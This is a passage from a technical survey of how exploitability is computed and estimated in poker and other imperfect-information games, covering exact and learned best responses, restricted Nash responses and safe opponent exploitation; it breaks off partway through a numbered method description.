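On the way down the game tree, the program multiplies the probabilities of the chance events and of the tested policy's actions to get the reach probability. It leaves out the responder's actions because they have not been chosen yet. At the end of each line of play, the program multiplies the payoff by the reach probability and adds the results for all the histories that the responder cannot tell apart. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or the tested policy acts, and keeps the highest value wherever the responder acts. The value at the root is the best response's expected payoff, and the actions that gave the highest values make up the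 best response.

Suppose player two in Kuhn poker chooses every action uniformly at random, and the responder is player one, holding the Queen. Player two then holds the Jack or the King, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. Player two has two equally likely replies to the opening action, so each combination of deal and reply has probability 1/12.

- If the responder bets, player two may fold, which contributes 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Player two may also call, which contributes 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Betting is worth 1/6.
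- If the responder passes, player two may also pass, which contributes 1/12 − 1/12 = 0. If player two bets, the responder can call for 0 or fold for −1/6, and so calls. Passing is worth 0.

The responder therefore bets with the Queen. The same steps give 1/2 for the King and −1/6 for the Jack, so a best response as player one wins half a chip per hand. As player two it wins 5/12 of a chip. NashConv is 11/12 and exploitability is 11/24, or about 0.458, which matches Li and colleagues' figure for a random player.

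If the responder chose the best action for each history, it would in effect see the hidden card. In the second seat, a responder with the Queen would then call a bet only when the opponent held the Jack. Its winnings would rise from 5/12 to 1/2, and the result would overstate how exploitable the random player is.

The best action can be found without computing the probability of each hidden card, because doing so would only divide the value of every action at an information state by the same number.

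### Best responses in limit Texas hold'em

This walk visits every state once. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A computer that processed three billion states per second would need about ten years. In 2011, Johanson's team cut the computation to just over a day on 72 processors while still finding an exact best response.

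Their main change was to walk through the public tree, which contains only what a spectator who can't see the private cards would know. In Kuhn's game, the public tree has nine nodes once the cards are dealt, one for each stage the betting can reach. The full tree has 54, because it repeats those nodes for each of the six deals.

At each public node, the program receives a reach probability for each hand the tested player might hold and returns a value for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder acts, the program picks the best action for each of the responder's hands separately. The arithmetic is the same as in the ordinary walk, but the program can look up the tested policy's probabilities once and reuse them for all of the responder's hands. This saves a lot of time in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold up to 1,326 pairs of cards and a policy may be too large to keep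 in memory. Johanson and colleagues estimated that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

They also found a faster way to compare hands at the end of a game. Checking every hand of one player against every hand of the other takes about n² steps for n hands. Because the result of a showdown depends only on which hand is stronger, the program can instead sort the hands by strength and go through the list once, updating the total probability of the opposing hands that are weaker, equal or stronger.

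The players cannot both hold the same card, so the program subtracts all opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the hand that contains both, because it subtracted that hand twice. This method gives exactly the same values and ran 7.7 times faster.

Two features of the game made the computation faster still. Suits are often interchangeable, and treating equivalent deals as one made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The result is exact only if the tested policy also treats those deals alike. The tree also splits into 24,570 separate parts at the start of the second betting round, and different processors could work on these parts at the same time. Each part took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days.

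### What the poker results showed

Johanson and colleagues measured over three dozen policies, using ten processor-years in all. Against a best responder, always calling loses 1,163 thousandths of a big blind per game and always raising loses 3,698, both more than the 750 lost by folding every hand. The competition entrants lost between 135 and 422. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong human player should aim to win at least 50, so even the best entrant had serious weaknesses.

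Most of the programs were built with a method called abstraction. The designers grouped similar hands to make a smaller game, computed a near-equilibrium for it and used the result in the real game. Before 2011 they could measure exploitability only in the smaller game. The new calculation showed that this could be misleading. As CFR ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, much as a machine learning model can overfit its training data.

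Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands in Texas hold'em, and finer abstractions lowered exploitability in all of them, though with diminishing returns. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where refining an abstraction made the resulting policy much more exploitable.

One of the policies in Polaris, the University of Alberta's program for the 2008 match against professionals, had been trained as if every win paid 7% extra. Surprisingly, it was less exploitable in the real game than a policy trained on the correct payoffs with an abstraction of the same size (227 compared with 235). Johanson and colleagues suggested that the distorted payoffs may have hidden some of the errors that abstraction introduced.

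PULPO's win in 2010 showed that lower exploitability did not always bring better tournament results. Programs with similar exploitability could also be far apart in direct matches. Littlerock was only slightly more exploitable than PULPO, at 422 against 399, but lost to it by 125 per game. Exploitability and tournament results agreed much better in 2012. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that Slumbot was the least exploitable of four programs measured from that year's competition, at 91, and won both events. Exploitability may therefore help predict who will win a tournament, but two competitions are too few to show how much.

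### The near-solution of 2015

Measuring exploitability in the real game allowed researchers to try to reduce it directly. With the abstraction from the University of Alberta's 2011 entry, ordinary CFR had produced a policy with an exploitability of 104. Training against a best responder in the real game reduced this to 37. A much larger abstraction reached 26.6 in 2012, but the rate of improvement suggested that reaching 1 would require an abstraction as large as the game itself.

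Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin then dropped abstraction altogether. In a 2015 paper that Johanson reprints in his thesis, they used CFR+, a variant of CFR that Tammelin had developed and that converges much faster in practice. Compression reduced the memory needed from 523 terabytes to 11. The computation took about three months on 4,800 processor cores, or just over 900 processor-years. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. (The 2015 paper gives the size of the game as 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, about a third of the 2011 count.)

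The paper calls the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a policy that secures at least the game value from the starting position, but not necessarily from every position that could arise. "Essentially" means the remaining error is too small for a human to detect in a lifetime of play, which the paper estimates at 60 million games.

This is because poker results vary so much. When Polaris played professionals in 2008, the standard deviation of its ordinary match results was roughly 5,000 to 6,000 thousandths of a big blind per game. Even with the lower figure, the average over 60 million games has a standard error of about 0.65. An opponent would need to win about 1.06 per game on average to be 95% confident of an advantage, but a perfect opponent would win only 0.986 on average.

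The Cepheus result also proves that the dealer has the advantage in this game. Cepheus's NashConv is twice its exploitability, so its two policies confine the game value to an interval less than two thousandths of a big blind wide. The dealer's expected winnings are positive throughout that interval.

### Exact tools for other large games

The computational shortcuts used for Texas hold'em depend partly on the rules of poker, and for many years few researchers had an exact calculation for other large games. When exact calculation is out of reach, researchers can train a responder to estimate exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues describe two other common choices, measuring exact exploitability in very small games and playing head-to-head matches in large ones, and consider both unsatisfactory. An agent can learn very precise probabilities for the few information states it keeps revisiting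 in a small game, but in a large game it has to play well in many situations it never met in training.

In 2025 they released exact calculations for five larger games:

| Game | States | Information states | Value to player one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
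| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Leduc poker, by comparison, has 936 information states. In liar's dice, players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The dark and phantom games hide each player's moves from the other. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

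An explicit tree with billions of states would take too much memory, so Rudolph and colleagues use the sequence form, which represents a policy by one number for each sequence of the player's own actions and observations. The number is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to those actions. Their package generates payoffs as needed instead of storing them all. In the four board games, it divides the 81 pairs of opening moves among several processor threads. For liar's dice, it uses the fact that bids are public, much as Johanson and colleagues used the public tree. An exact result takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, which makes it practical to test thousands of trained policies. The package also computes exact head-to-head scores and works with OpenSpiel.

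In ordinary Dark Hex, exploitability depends only on how well the agent plays as player one. The game's value is 1, which means that player one can always win without seeing the opponent's moves, so a best response as player one beats every policy for player two, good or bad. Four of the five games are rather similar to each other, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge.

Programs that search during play need an extra step because they do not store a probability for every action. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the code of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many continuations. The resulting programs rated at or near the top in comparisons with 15 established search methods across more than 400 games.

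Li and colleagues measured exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a smaller version of liar's dice. They ran the search 20 times at each information state, averaged its choices, and computed exact best responses to the resulting table, which is only an estimate of how the program plays.

In Leduc poker, with 1,000 simulations per move, standard tree search had an exploitability of 1.52. The rewritten search procedure lowered this to 0.95, and adding rules for suggesting moves and judging positions lowered it to 0.91. All three were far more exploitable than the policy from 100 rounds of CFR, which had an exploitability of 0.096.

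The language model had also written a module for guessing hidden cards from an opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, although results varied widely between runs. Averaged over all the settings tested, the increases were only 0.06 and 0.02, and exploitability fell slightly in Kuhn poker.

Li and colleagues explain the increases by noting that a worst-case opponent can act in ways that make such guesses wrong. The training process may also have contributed, since it scored new programs against a fixed opponent and replaced that opponent only when progress stalled. A module that guessed this opponent's cards well could have improved the score without making the program harder for a best responder to beat.

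## Estimating exploitability with a learned best responder

Researchers still cannot compute exact best responses in many of the largest games. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any number of their remaining chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. In such games, researchers search for a good response or train one, and use its winnings to estimate the policy's exploitability.

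### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let b be an exact best response to a policy π, and let b̂ be the response that search or training actually produced. No opponent earns more against π than b does, so

u(b̂, π) ≤ u(b, π)

Apart from sampling error, the estimate cannot exceed the true exploitability. The same holds for an estimate from any opponent that follows the rules, including a fixed one. For example, in the Leduc poker match between the A2C agent and a near-equilibrium player, the winner took only about 30% of what a best responder would have won.

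A successful exploit proves that the policy has a weakness, and anyone with both programs can confirm it by running the match again. Failure to find an exploit is only weak evidence that the policy is sound, because the responder may have trained too briefly, started from a poor initial point or used an algorithm unsuited to the game.

A learned responder's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, so they can't establish which of two policies is less exploitable. Suppose responders win 0.2 per game from policy A and 0.4 from policy B. B's exploitability is at least 0.4, but A's could be 0.2 or 0.9. Proving that A is less exploitable would take an upper bound on what a best responder could win from it.

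*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) describes how such a guarantee would bound the error in NashConv. If the values of the two players' responses are certified to be within ε₁ and ε₂ of the best possible, their sum gives NashConv with an error of at most ε₁ + ε₂. An exact walk through the game tree has no error. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a neural network provides no such certificate, however long the training runs.

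### Local best response

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a responder that takes little compute. It needs no training because it calculates each move during play.

The responder keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the opponent might hold. At the start of a hand, every pair that contains none of the responder's own cards is equally likely. After each action by the opponent, the responder multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the tested policy would take that action with those cards, then rescales the results to sum to one. This update is Bayes' rule, and it is exact because the responder has access to the policy.

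To choose a move, the responder looks one action ahead. It allows for the opponent folding at once, but otherwise assumes that both players will check or call until the end. Let P be the number of chips in the pot, c the number the responder must add to call, and w its probability of winning against the opponent's likely cards. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c

For a raise of a chips, let f be the probability that the opponent folds and w′ the probability of winning against the hands that would stay in. The raise is worth

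fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

The responder picks the option with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call and the responder would win 40% of the time. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Suppose also that a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold 60% of the time, and that the responder would win 25% of the time when called. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the responder bets.

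The estimate is the responder's average winnings over many hands. It is a lower bound on exploitability, however crude the responder's rule, as long as the responder sees only what a player could see. Some poker programs randomise when translating an unfamiliar bet size into one they have a policy for, so the responder has to estimate their action probabilities from repeated samples. Lisý and Bowling use a separate sample for the move the program actually makes, so the responder has no knowledge of that draw.

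Because local best response looks only a short way ahead, it wins less than it could against a player who always calls. The best response to this player is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win. With 200 big blinds each, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, so it won only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

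### Losses in leading no-limit programs

The top three programs in the no-limit event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were very close, beating one another by at most 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs from the University of Alberta. All four grouped similar cards together and considered only a few bet sizes. A fifth program distinguished every hand but had a policy for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. It played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

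The table gives the responder's winnings from three of these programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Options open to the responder | Slumbot | Act1 | Program without card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

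All four programs that grouped cards lost more than 3 big blinds per hand in their worst test, and the older Alberta program lost about 5. Folding every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Programs separated by a few hundredths of a big blind in competition therefore had weaknesses over a hundred times as large as the gap between them.

Card grouping caused a large part of the programs' losses. Their simplified games nearly always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so a responder that used only those two sizes kept play within situations the programs had already solved. Slumbot still lost about 4 big blinds per hand to this responder.

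The program without card grouping had a different weakness. When limited to the same two bet sizes, local best response lost 536 thousandths to it, although an exact best responder with that limit would win 90. A negative result gives no information, because exploitability is never below zero. Local best response won 2,403 once it could use bet sizes for which the program had no policy of its own.

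The estimates also depend heavily on the responder's settings. Slumbot's losses ranged from about 500 to over 4,000. Allowing 56 bet sizes instead of two in the last two rounds lowered the estimate, even though having more options can never hurt a best responder. The ranking changed too, with Slumbot appearing more exploitable than Act1 in three of the four tests in the table but much less exploitable in the fourth.

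### Learning what a position is worth

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker, and it is not obvious what would replace that rule in another game. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns how much a position is worth against the tested policy. They published the method, approximate best response, in 2020 and a revised study in 2022. It works as follows:

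1. Freeze the tested policy.
2. At each of the responder's decisions, compute the exact probability of every hidden state that fits what the responder has seen, given the policy and the opponent's actions so far.
3. Draw one hidden state from these probabilities and simulate play from there. The frozen policy chooses the opponent's moves. The responder favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends or that it has rarely tried.
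4. When the simulation reaches a new position, ask the network for its value. If the game has ended, use the actual result.
5. Update the statistics for the positions visited and repeat. After the last simulation, choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.
6. Train the network to predict the final results of games and the moves that the search preferred.

The search keeps one set of statistics per information state, as any legal responder must. Earlier versions of this kind of search did not draw hidden states from the exact probabilities. They could beat basic agents but would not reach an exact best response even with unlimited simulations.

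The method works only in some games because it computes the probabilities exactly. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the program must list every history in the information state and work out how likely the opponent was to reach it. This is manageable for two hidden cards, but not for games with vast numbers of hidden states.

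If a policy is slow to run, or returns moves without probabilities, a tester can train a network to imitate it and have the responder use the imitation during its search. A poor imitation weakens the response, but the estimate is still a lower bound on exploitability because the final matches use the real policy.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method by measuring what share of an exact best responder's winnings the learned responder earned. Against a random player, it earned 98% in Leduc poker and 95% to 97% in three sizes of Goofspiel, a bidding card game. Because random players have obvious weaknesses, the team also ran a harder test against policies produced by ten iterations of CFR+. There the learned responder earned between 94.9% and 99.9% across seven small games.

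In limit Texas hold'em, where exact values exist, they also compared it with local best response. The figures are NashConv in thousandths of a big blind:

| Tested policy | Local best response | Learned responder | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better than the learned responder against the player who always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct for that player. Against the random player, it finds only 65% of the true value, while the learned responder finds 90%.

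Timbers and colleagues' responder did less well against Slumbot. It won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction made with the help of the program's author. Local best response, a simple rule, won less than this trained network with search when it could bet in every round, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when it could bet only in the last two. Good results in small games therefore do not guarantee that a responder will come close to the true exploitability in a large one.

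### Chess and Go

In Timbers and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the responder failed against chess agents that had trained for longer. In Go, it found a way to exploit the scoring.

The Go result proves that the agent had a flaw. The chess result could mean either that the longer-trained agents were hard to beat or that the responder was too weak at chess. The 2022 study gives some reason to suspect that the responder was too weak. Against a player choosing moves at random, the responder earned 100% of the available reward in Go but only about 90% in chess, assuming that a best responder would always win.

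The 2022 study also compared two Go agents built in the style of AlphaZero. The standard agent learned the value of a position from the final result, as AlphaZero does, and the other learned it from its own estimate 25 steps later. The standard agent won only 23.25% of its games against the other, but it looked less exploitable because the responder won roughly 20% of games against it and 40% against the other agent.

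Timbers and colleagues then changed how the responder trained. AlphaZero's strength depends on how many continuations it simulates before each move, so they started with a target that simulated only one and raised the number in stages to the full 800. With this curriculum the responder won around 90% of games. The earlier figures of 20% and 40% were both correct as lower bounds, but they partly reflected how hard it is to start learning against a strong opponent that wins nearly every game. (Later exploiters have beaten much stronger Go programs.)

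### Policies with the same exploitability

Even when measured exactly, exploitability cannot distinguish a policy with one flaw from a policy with thousands if a best responder beats both in every game. For example, a deterministic chess program might play superbly except that one sequence of moves leads it into a lost position. A best responder would repeat that sequence and win every game. A program that resigns on its first move also loses every game, which is the worst possible result, so the two are equally exploitable.

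Timbers and colleagues proposed looking at how much training the responder needs as well as how much it finally wins. They demonstrated this in Leduc poker with two policies of almost equal exploitability, one from seven rounds of CFR+ (1.01) and one that always folded (1). The responder took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ policy.

This distinguishes between policies that are equally exploitable. It also matters in practice, because a flaw that takes enormous effort to find is less likely to trouble a program whose opponents have little access to it. But the amount of training also depends on the responder. If one method finds an exploit after a million games, another might need only a thousand. Measured effort is therefore an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, and a high measurement can give false reassurance, just as a low estimate of exploitability can.

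The curriculum in Go is one example, because it made the same kind of target much easier to beat. Slumbot is another, because local best response could win 4 big blinds per hand from it with no training, while a tester who had tried only the learned responder would have concluded that this was very difficult.

The effort needed to find an exploit also depends on where the responder starts. A responder that begins with random play has to learn the game before it can reach the situations in which a strong program makes mistakes, but it doesn't have to learn anything to beat a program that resigns at once. Some of the measured effort therefore reflects the difficulty of the game and would disappear if the responder began as a competent player. Effort also falls sharply once an exploit is published, because the next opponent can copy it.

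The measure is most useful for comparing policies when the kind of responder, starting point and training budget are the same. A full learning curve is better than a single number because two curves can cross. One policy may lose a little almost immediately and never lose much more, while another loses very little for a long time and then starts losing heavily.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often compute exploitability exactly in small games and train responders in larger ones. In *NashPG*, a study of a training method for games with hidden information, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed exact values for four games. For liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, they trained responders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the same responder architecture and 10,000 training updates for every policy they tested.

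Giving responders equal training budgets makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. In these games the tested policies trained for up to 250,000 updates, 25 times as many as the responders. Yu and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds and also report direct matches of 1,024 games. The two rankings broadly agreed, which they take as some evidence that the estimates are informative. This is reassuring, but direct matches could miss the same weaknesses as an undertrained responder.

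To reduce the role of luck in the responder's training, Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained ten PPO responders for each seat from different random starts and tested each over 100,000 games. They then added the highest scores from the two seats. They call the result a "budgeted lower bound" and warn against comparing it with exact values or with estimates made with other budgets.

Keeping the best of several responders is sound, because each gives a valid lower bound on exploitability and the highest is the most informative. Using the same games to choose the best responder and to score it introduces a small upward bias, because the chosen responder has probably also been lucky. In a game that pays between −1 and +1, the highest score among ten equally good responders would overstate their value by at most about 0.005 after 100,000 games each, but could overstate it by about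 0.05 after 1,000. Scoring the chosen responder on fresh games removes the bias.

In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found that adding their method to an existing training algorithm lowered the estimated NashConv from 0.356 to 0.168, but the agents trained with and without it won about equally often against each other. Holeček and Lisý trust the estimate more, because a match measures strength against only one opponent. However, the new agent's weaknesses may just have been harder for PPO to find.

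Ten responders that use the same algorithm may all miss the same weaknesses. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026), which studies games with up to 10,000 agents, used three kinds of responder and kept the highest result. Two used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the third chose the action that looked best one step ahead. The experience with Slumbot suggests that a simple responder like the third is worth including, since it may succeed where training fails.

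Their results also show why the scale matters. They report exploitability below 0.05 in all three test games at the largest size, after dividing it by the maximum reward times H/(1 − γ). H is the number of steps, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If H were 100 and γ were 0.99, the divisor would be 10,000 times the maximum reward, but discounted rewards could never total more than 100 times that maximum. A small reported value could therefore still mean a large loss.

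In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) applied the test to Liar's Poker, in which players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. In the three-player version, they trained a separate responder for each seat against two frozen copies of their agent, Solly. An early version of Solly lost about 1 unit per round to the responder, and later versions lost about 0.25. A responder could average at most 2 units per round, by winning every round with a successful bid.

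Dewey and colleagues also tried responders with a network four times as wide, but these did not win more than the original ones. This makes it less likely that the network's size was holding the estimate down, but it does not rule out a problem with the learning algorithm. The estimate probably fell from 1 to 0.25 because further training removed some of Solly's weaknesses and made others harder to find.

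Strong conclusions are easier to support when the exploiter wins. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training PPO exploiters to convergence against agents produced by several methods, and the exploiters won more than half their games against every agent. In an evenly balanced game, this shows that none of the agents had reached an equilibrium. It does not show how far they were from one, since a win rate only slightly above one half would support the same conclusion.

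### What to disclose

A report on approximate exploitability should specify exactly what the testers froze. Many programs search before each move, and a version with less search may be much easier to beat. In the Go experiments, the responder's simulations used AlphaZero's network without its search, but AlphaZero used its full search in the actual games. The report should also specify whether the responder could read the policy's probabilities or only observe its moves, since this affects how easily an outsider could repeat the exploit.

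Readers need to know the responder's algorithm, starting point and training budget, how many responders the testers trained, and how they chose among them. Learning curves also help readers judge the estimate. If the responder's winnings were still rising when training stopped, the estimate is probably too low. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the responder may be stuck, as one apparently was in Go before the curriculum.

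One way to check a responder is to run it against policies whose exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues found simple poker policies especially useful while developing their method. Policies with subtler flaws, such as those from a few rounds of CFR+, are a harder test. If the responder finds only half of a known weakness in a small version of the game, it is unlikely to find everything in the full version.

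The report should give results for each seat in the game's own units, say whether the total is NashConv or an average, and explain what any error bars cover. Holeček and Lisý's intervals, for example, cover variation between ten training runs of the tested method but not variation between responders. Extra test games give a more precise estimate of what a given responder wins, but they don't show what a better one would win.

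If several studies have tested the same policy under the same rules, the highest reliable estimate is the one to quote. For Slumbot that is the 4,020 from local best response, even though the learned responder came later and is more general. Testers should also publish unsuccessful attempts, with their budgets, and describe them as failures to find an exploit, not as evidence that the policy is unexploitable. Releasing the responder and the games it won lets others confirm the weakness and gives the policy's developers specific positions to study.

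## Opponents that are only partly fitted to the policy

Few real opponents know a policy well enough to play the best reply to it, so testing against a best responder can be too pessimistic. A developer who expects weak opponents may care more about how much a policy wins from them than about how exploitable it is. A more exploitable policy may win more, as PULPO did in 2010.

An equilibrium policy cannot be exploited, but it may win very little from a weak opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated how much it wins from several weak players of Kuhn's three-card poker. One of these players bets with every Jack and calls with every Queen. Averaged over the two seats, an equilibrium policy only breaks even against this player, while a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand. The player's only mistake is making these plays too often, and an equilibrium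 policy gains nothing from this. Even against a player who never bets and always folds to a bet, the equilibrium policy wins only 0.14 chips per hand, while betting every time would win 1.

A best response to a weak player may lose heavily to other players. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) demonstrated this in limit Texas hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They modelled each of seven programs by recording how often it chose each action, typically over five million hands. They then computed a best response to each model in a simplified game. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 big blinds per hand from it, but lost to all seven of the other programs it played. The best responses to the other six modelled programs all lost to A60.

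### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the player prepares for an opponent that is partly fixed and partly fitted. Before each game, the opponent is randomly assigned either to follow m, a model of the opponent, with probability p, or to play freely. The player cannot see which was assigned. A restricted Nash response is the player's policy in an equilibrium of this modified game.

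When the opponent is free, it plays a best response. A policy π therefore scores

p · U(π, m) + (1 − p) · W(π)

where U(π, m) is its average score against the model and W(π) its score against a best responder. The restricted Nash response maximises this sum. If p is 0, only the worst case counts and the result is an equilibrium policy. If p is 1, only the model counts and the result is a pure best response to it.

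Suppose the model is the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. As p rises, the response changes only twice:

| Value of p | Restricted Nash response | Score against the model | Score against a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniform mix | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +1/4 | −1 |

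The mixture in the middle row averages 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 against the model, because paper averages 1/4 and rock 0. A best responder to the mixture can play paper, which draws with paper and beats rock, and so average 1/3. Scissors also averages 1/3, because it wins two games out of three and loses the other.

When p is below 2/3, the free opponent can cancel out the model's bias. At p = 1/2, for example, it plays rock only a sixth of the time, so each move has an overall frequency of one third and there is nothing to exploit. The mixture of paper and rock becomes better than the uniform mix when p/6 > (1 − p)/3, or p > 2/3. Always playing paper becomes better still when p/4 − (1 − p) > p/6 − (1 − p)/3, or p > 8/9.

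Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, no policy with the same or lower exploitability than the restricted response wins more against the model. Such a policy would have a higher U and at least as high a W, so its total would be higher too, but the restricted response already maximizes that total.

A simpler compromise is to choose at random, before each game, between the best response and an equilibrium policy. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes this as a useful baseline. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper in a third of the games and uses the uniform mix in the rest also loses 1/3 to a best responder, but wins only 1/12 from the rock-heavy opponent, half as much as the restricted response. This player still chooses scissors in two games out of nine. The restricted response plays rock instead, which does better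 against the rock-heavy opponent and also beats scissors, the best reply to paper.

The 2007 poker experiments gave similar results. For the restricted response to A60, the team chose p so that a best responder in the simplified game would win about 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Policy | Winnings from A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 56 | 0 |
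| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to the model of A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and it lost little to other programs. Its exploitability of 100 applies only to the simplified game, however, and may have been much higher in the real game.

The team also tested a program that switched between four such responses during a match, based on their results so far. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two competition programs that the team had not used to build the responses. A version that switched between ordinary best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

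### Models built from limited data

The proof shows that a restricted response makes the best use of the model, but the real opponent may play differently from the model. Johanson and Bowling built models of a program similar to the Polaris policy that had been trained as if every win paid 7% extra. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real program. This was partly because the model defaulted to always calling in situations where the program had never been observed.

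Their solution, the data biased response, sets the probability of following the model separately at each information state. If the observer has seen the opponent act there n times, one version of the rule uses

P(n) = P_max · n / (s + n)

With s = 1, the probability is half of P_max after one observation and ten elevenths of it after ten. Where there are no observations, the opponent can play anything, so the response is computed against its worst-case play. In another version, the probability rises linearly and reaches P_max at ten observations. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, these responses gained very little, but they became only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1.

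### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts a possible loss from the first game. Safe exploitation is stricter. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as play that tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the game value on average.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, argued that a player cannot safely risk past winnings to exploit an opponent. They imagined a player who has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a fair game and then risks up to $1 in each of the next 50. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium policy all along and lost through bad luck. In that case, the player's expected winnings from the first 50 rounds were zero, and the later risks could make the expected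 total negative.

The same two researchers corrected the claim in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Past winnings may be luck, but a player can safely risk what the opponent's mistakes have given away. The player keeps an allowance k, which starts at 0, and in each round may use any policy with an exploitability of at most k. After the round,

new k = k + (expected score against what the opponent did − v*)

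k is the running total of the player's expected winnings above the game value. The expectation averages over the player's own random choices, so a lucky draw adds nothing to k. A policy cannot lose more than its exploitability on average, so k never falls below 0, and the player's expected total never falls below what an equilibrium policy guarantees.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the allowance never grows. The uniform mix has an expected score of 0 against every move, so even an opponent who always plays rock adds nothing to the allowance, and the 2011 conclusion holds. Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which costs one chip. After one forfeit, the allowance k is 1. The player can then play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third for at least three rounds, because this mix risks 1/3 per round. The allowance grows by 2/3 each time the opponent plays rock and shrinks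 by 1/3 each time the opponent plays paper or scissors.

Hidden cards make the rule harder to apply. If an opponent folds without showing a hand, the player usually cannot tell whether the fold was a mistake and, to stay safe, must assume it was not. Jeary and Turrini point out another difficulty in large games. Current methods usually need to start from an equilibrium policy, and nobody can compute one for no-limit Texas hold'em. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a looser standard for programs that are already somewhat exploitable, requiring only that adapting to an opponent not make them more exploitable.

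### Checking each response before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed budget instead of an allowance that the opponent's mistakes have to fund. In Leduc poker, their program may use any policy with an exploitability of at most 0.15 chips per hand. It works as follows:

1. Count the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation, such as facing a raise with a pair.
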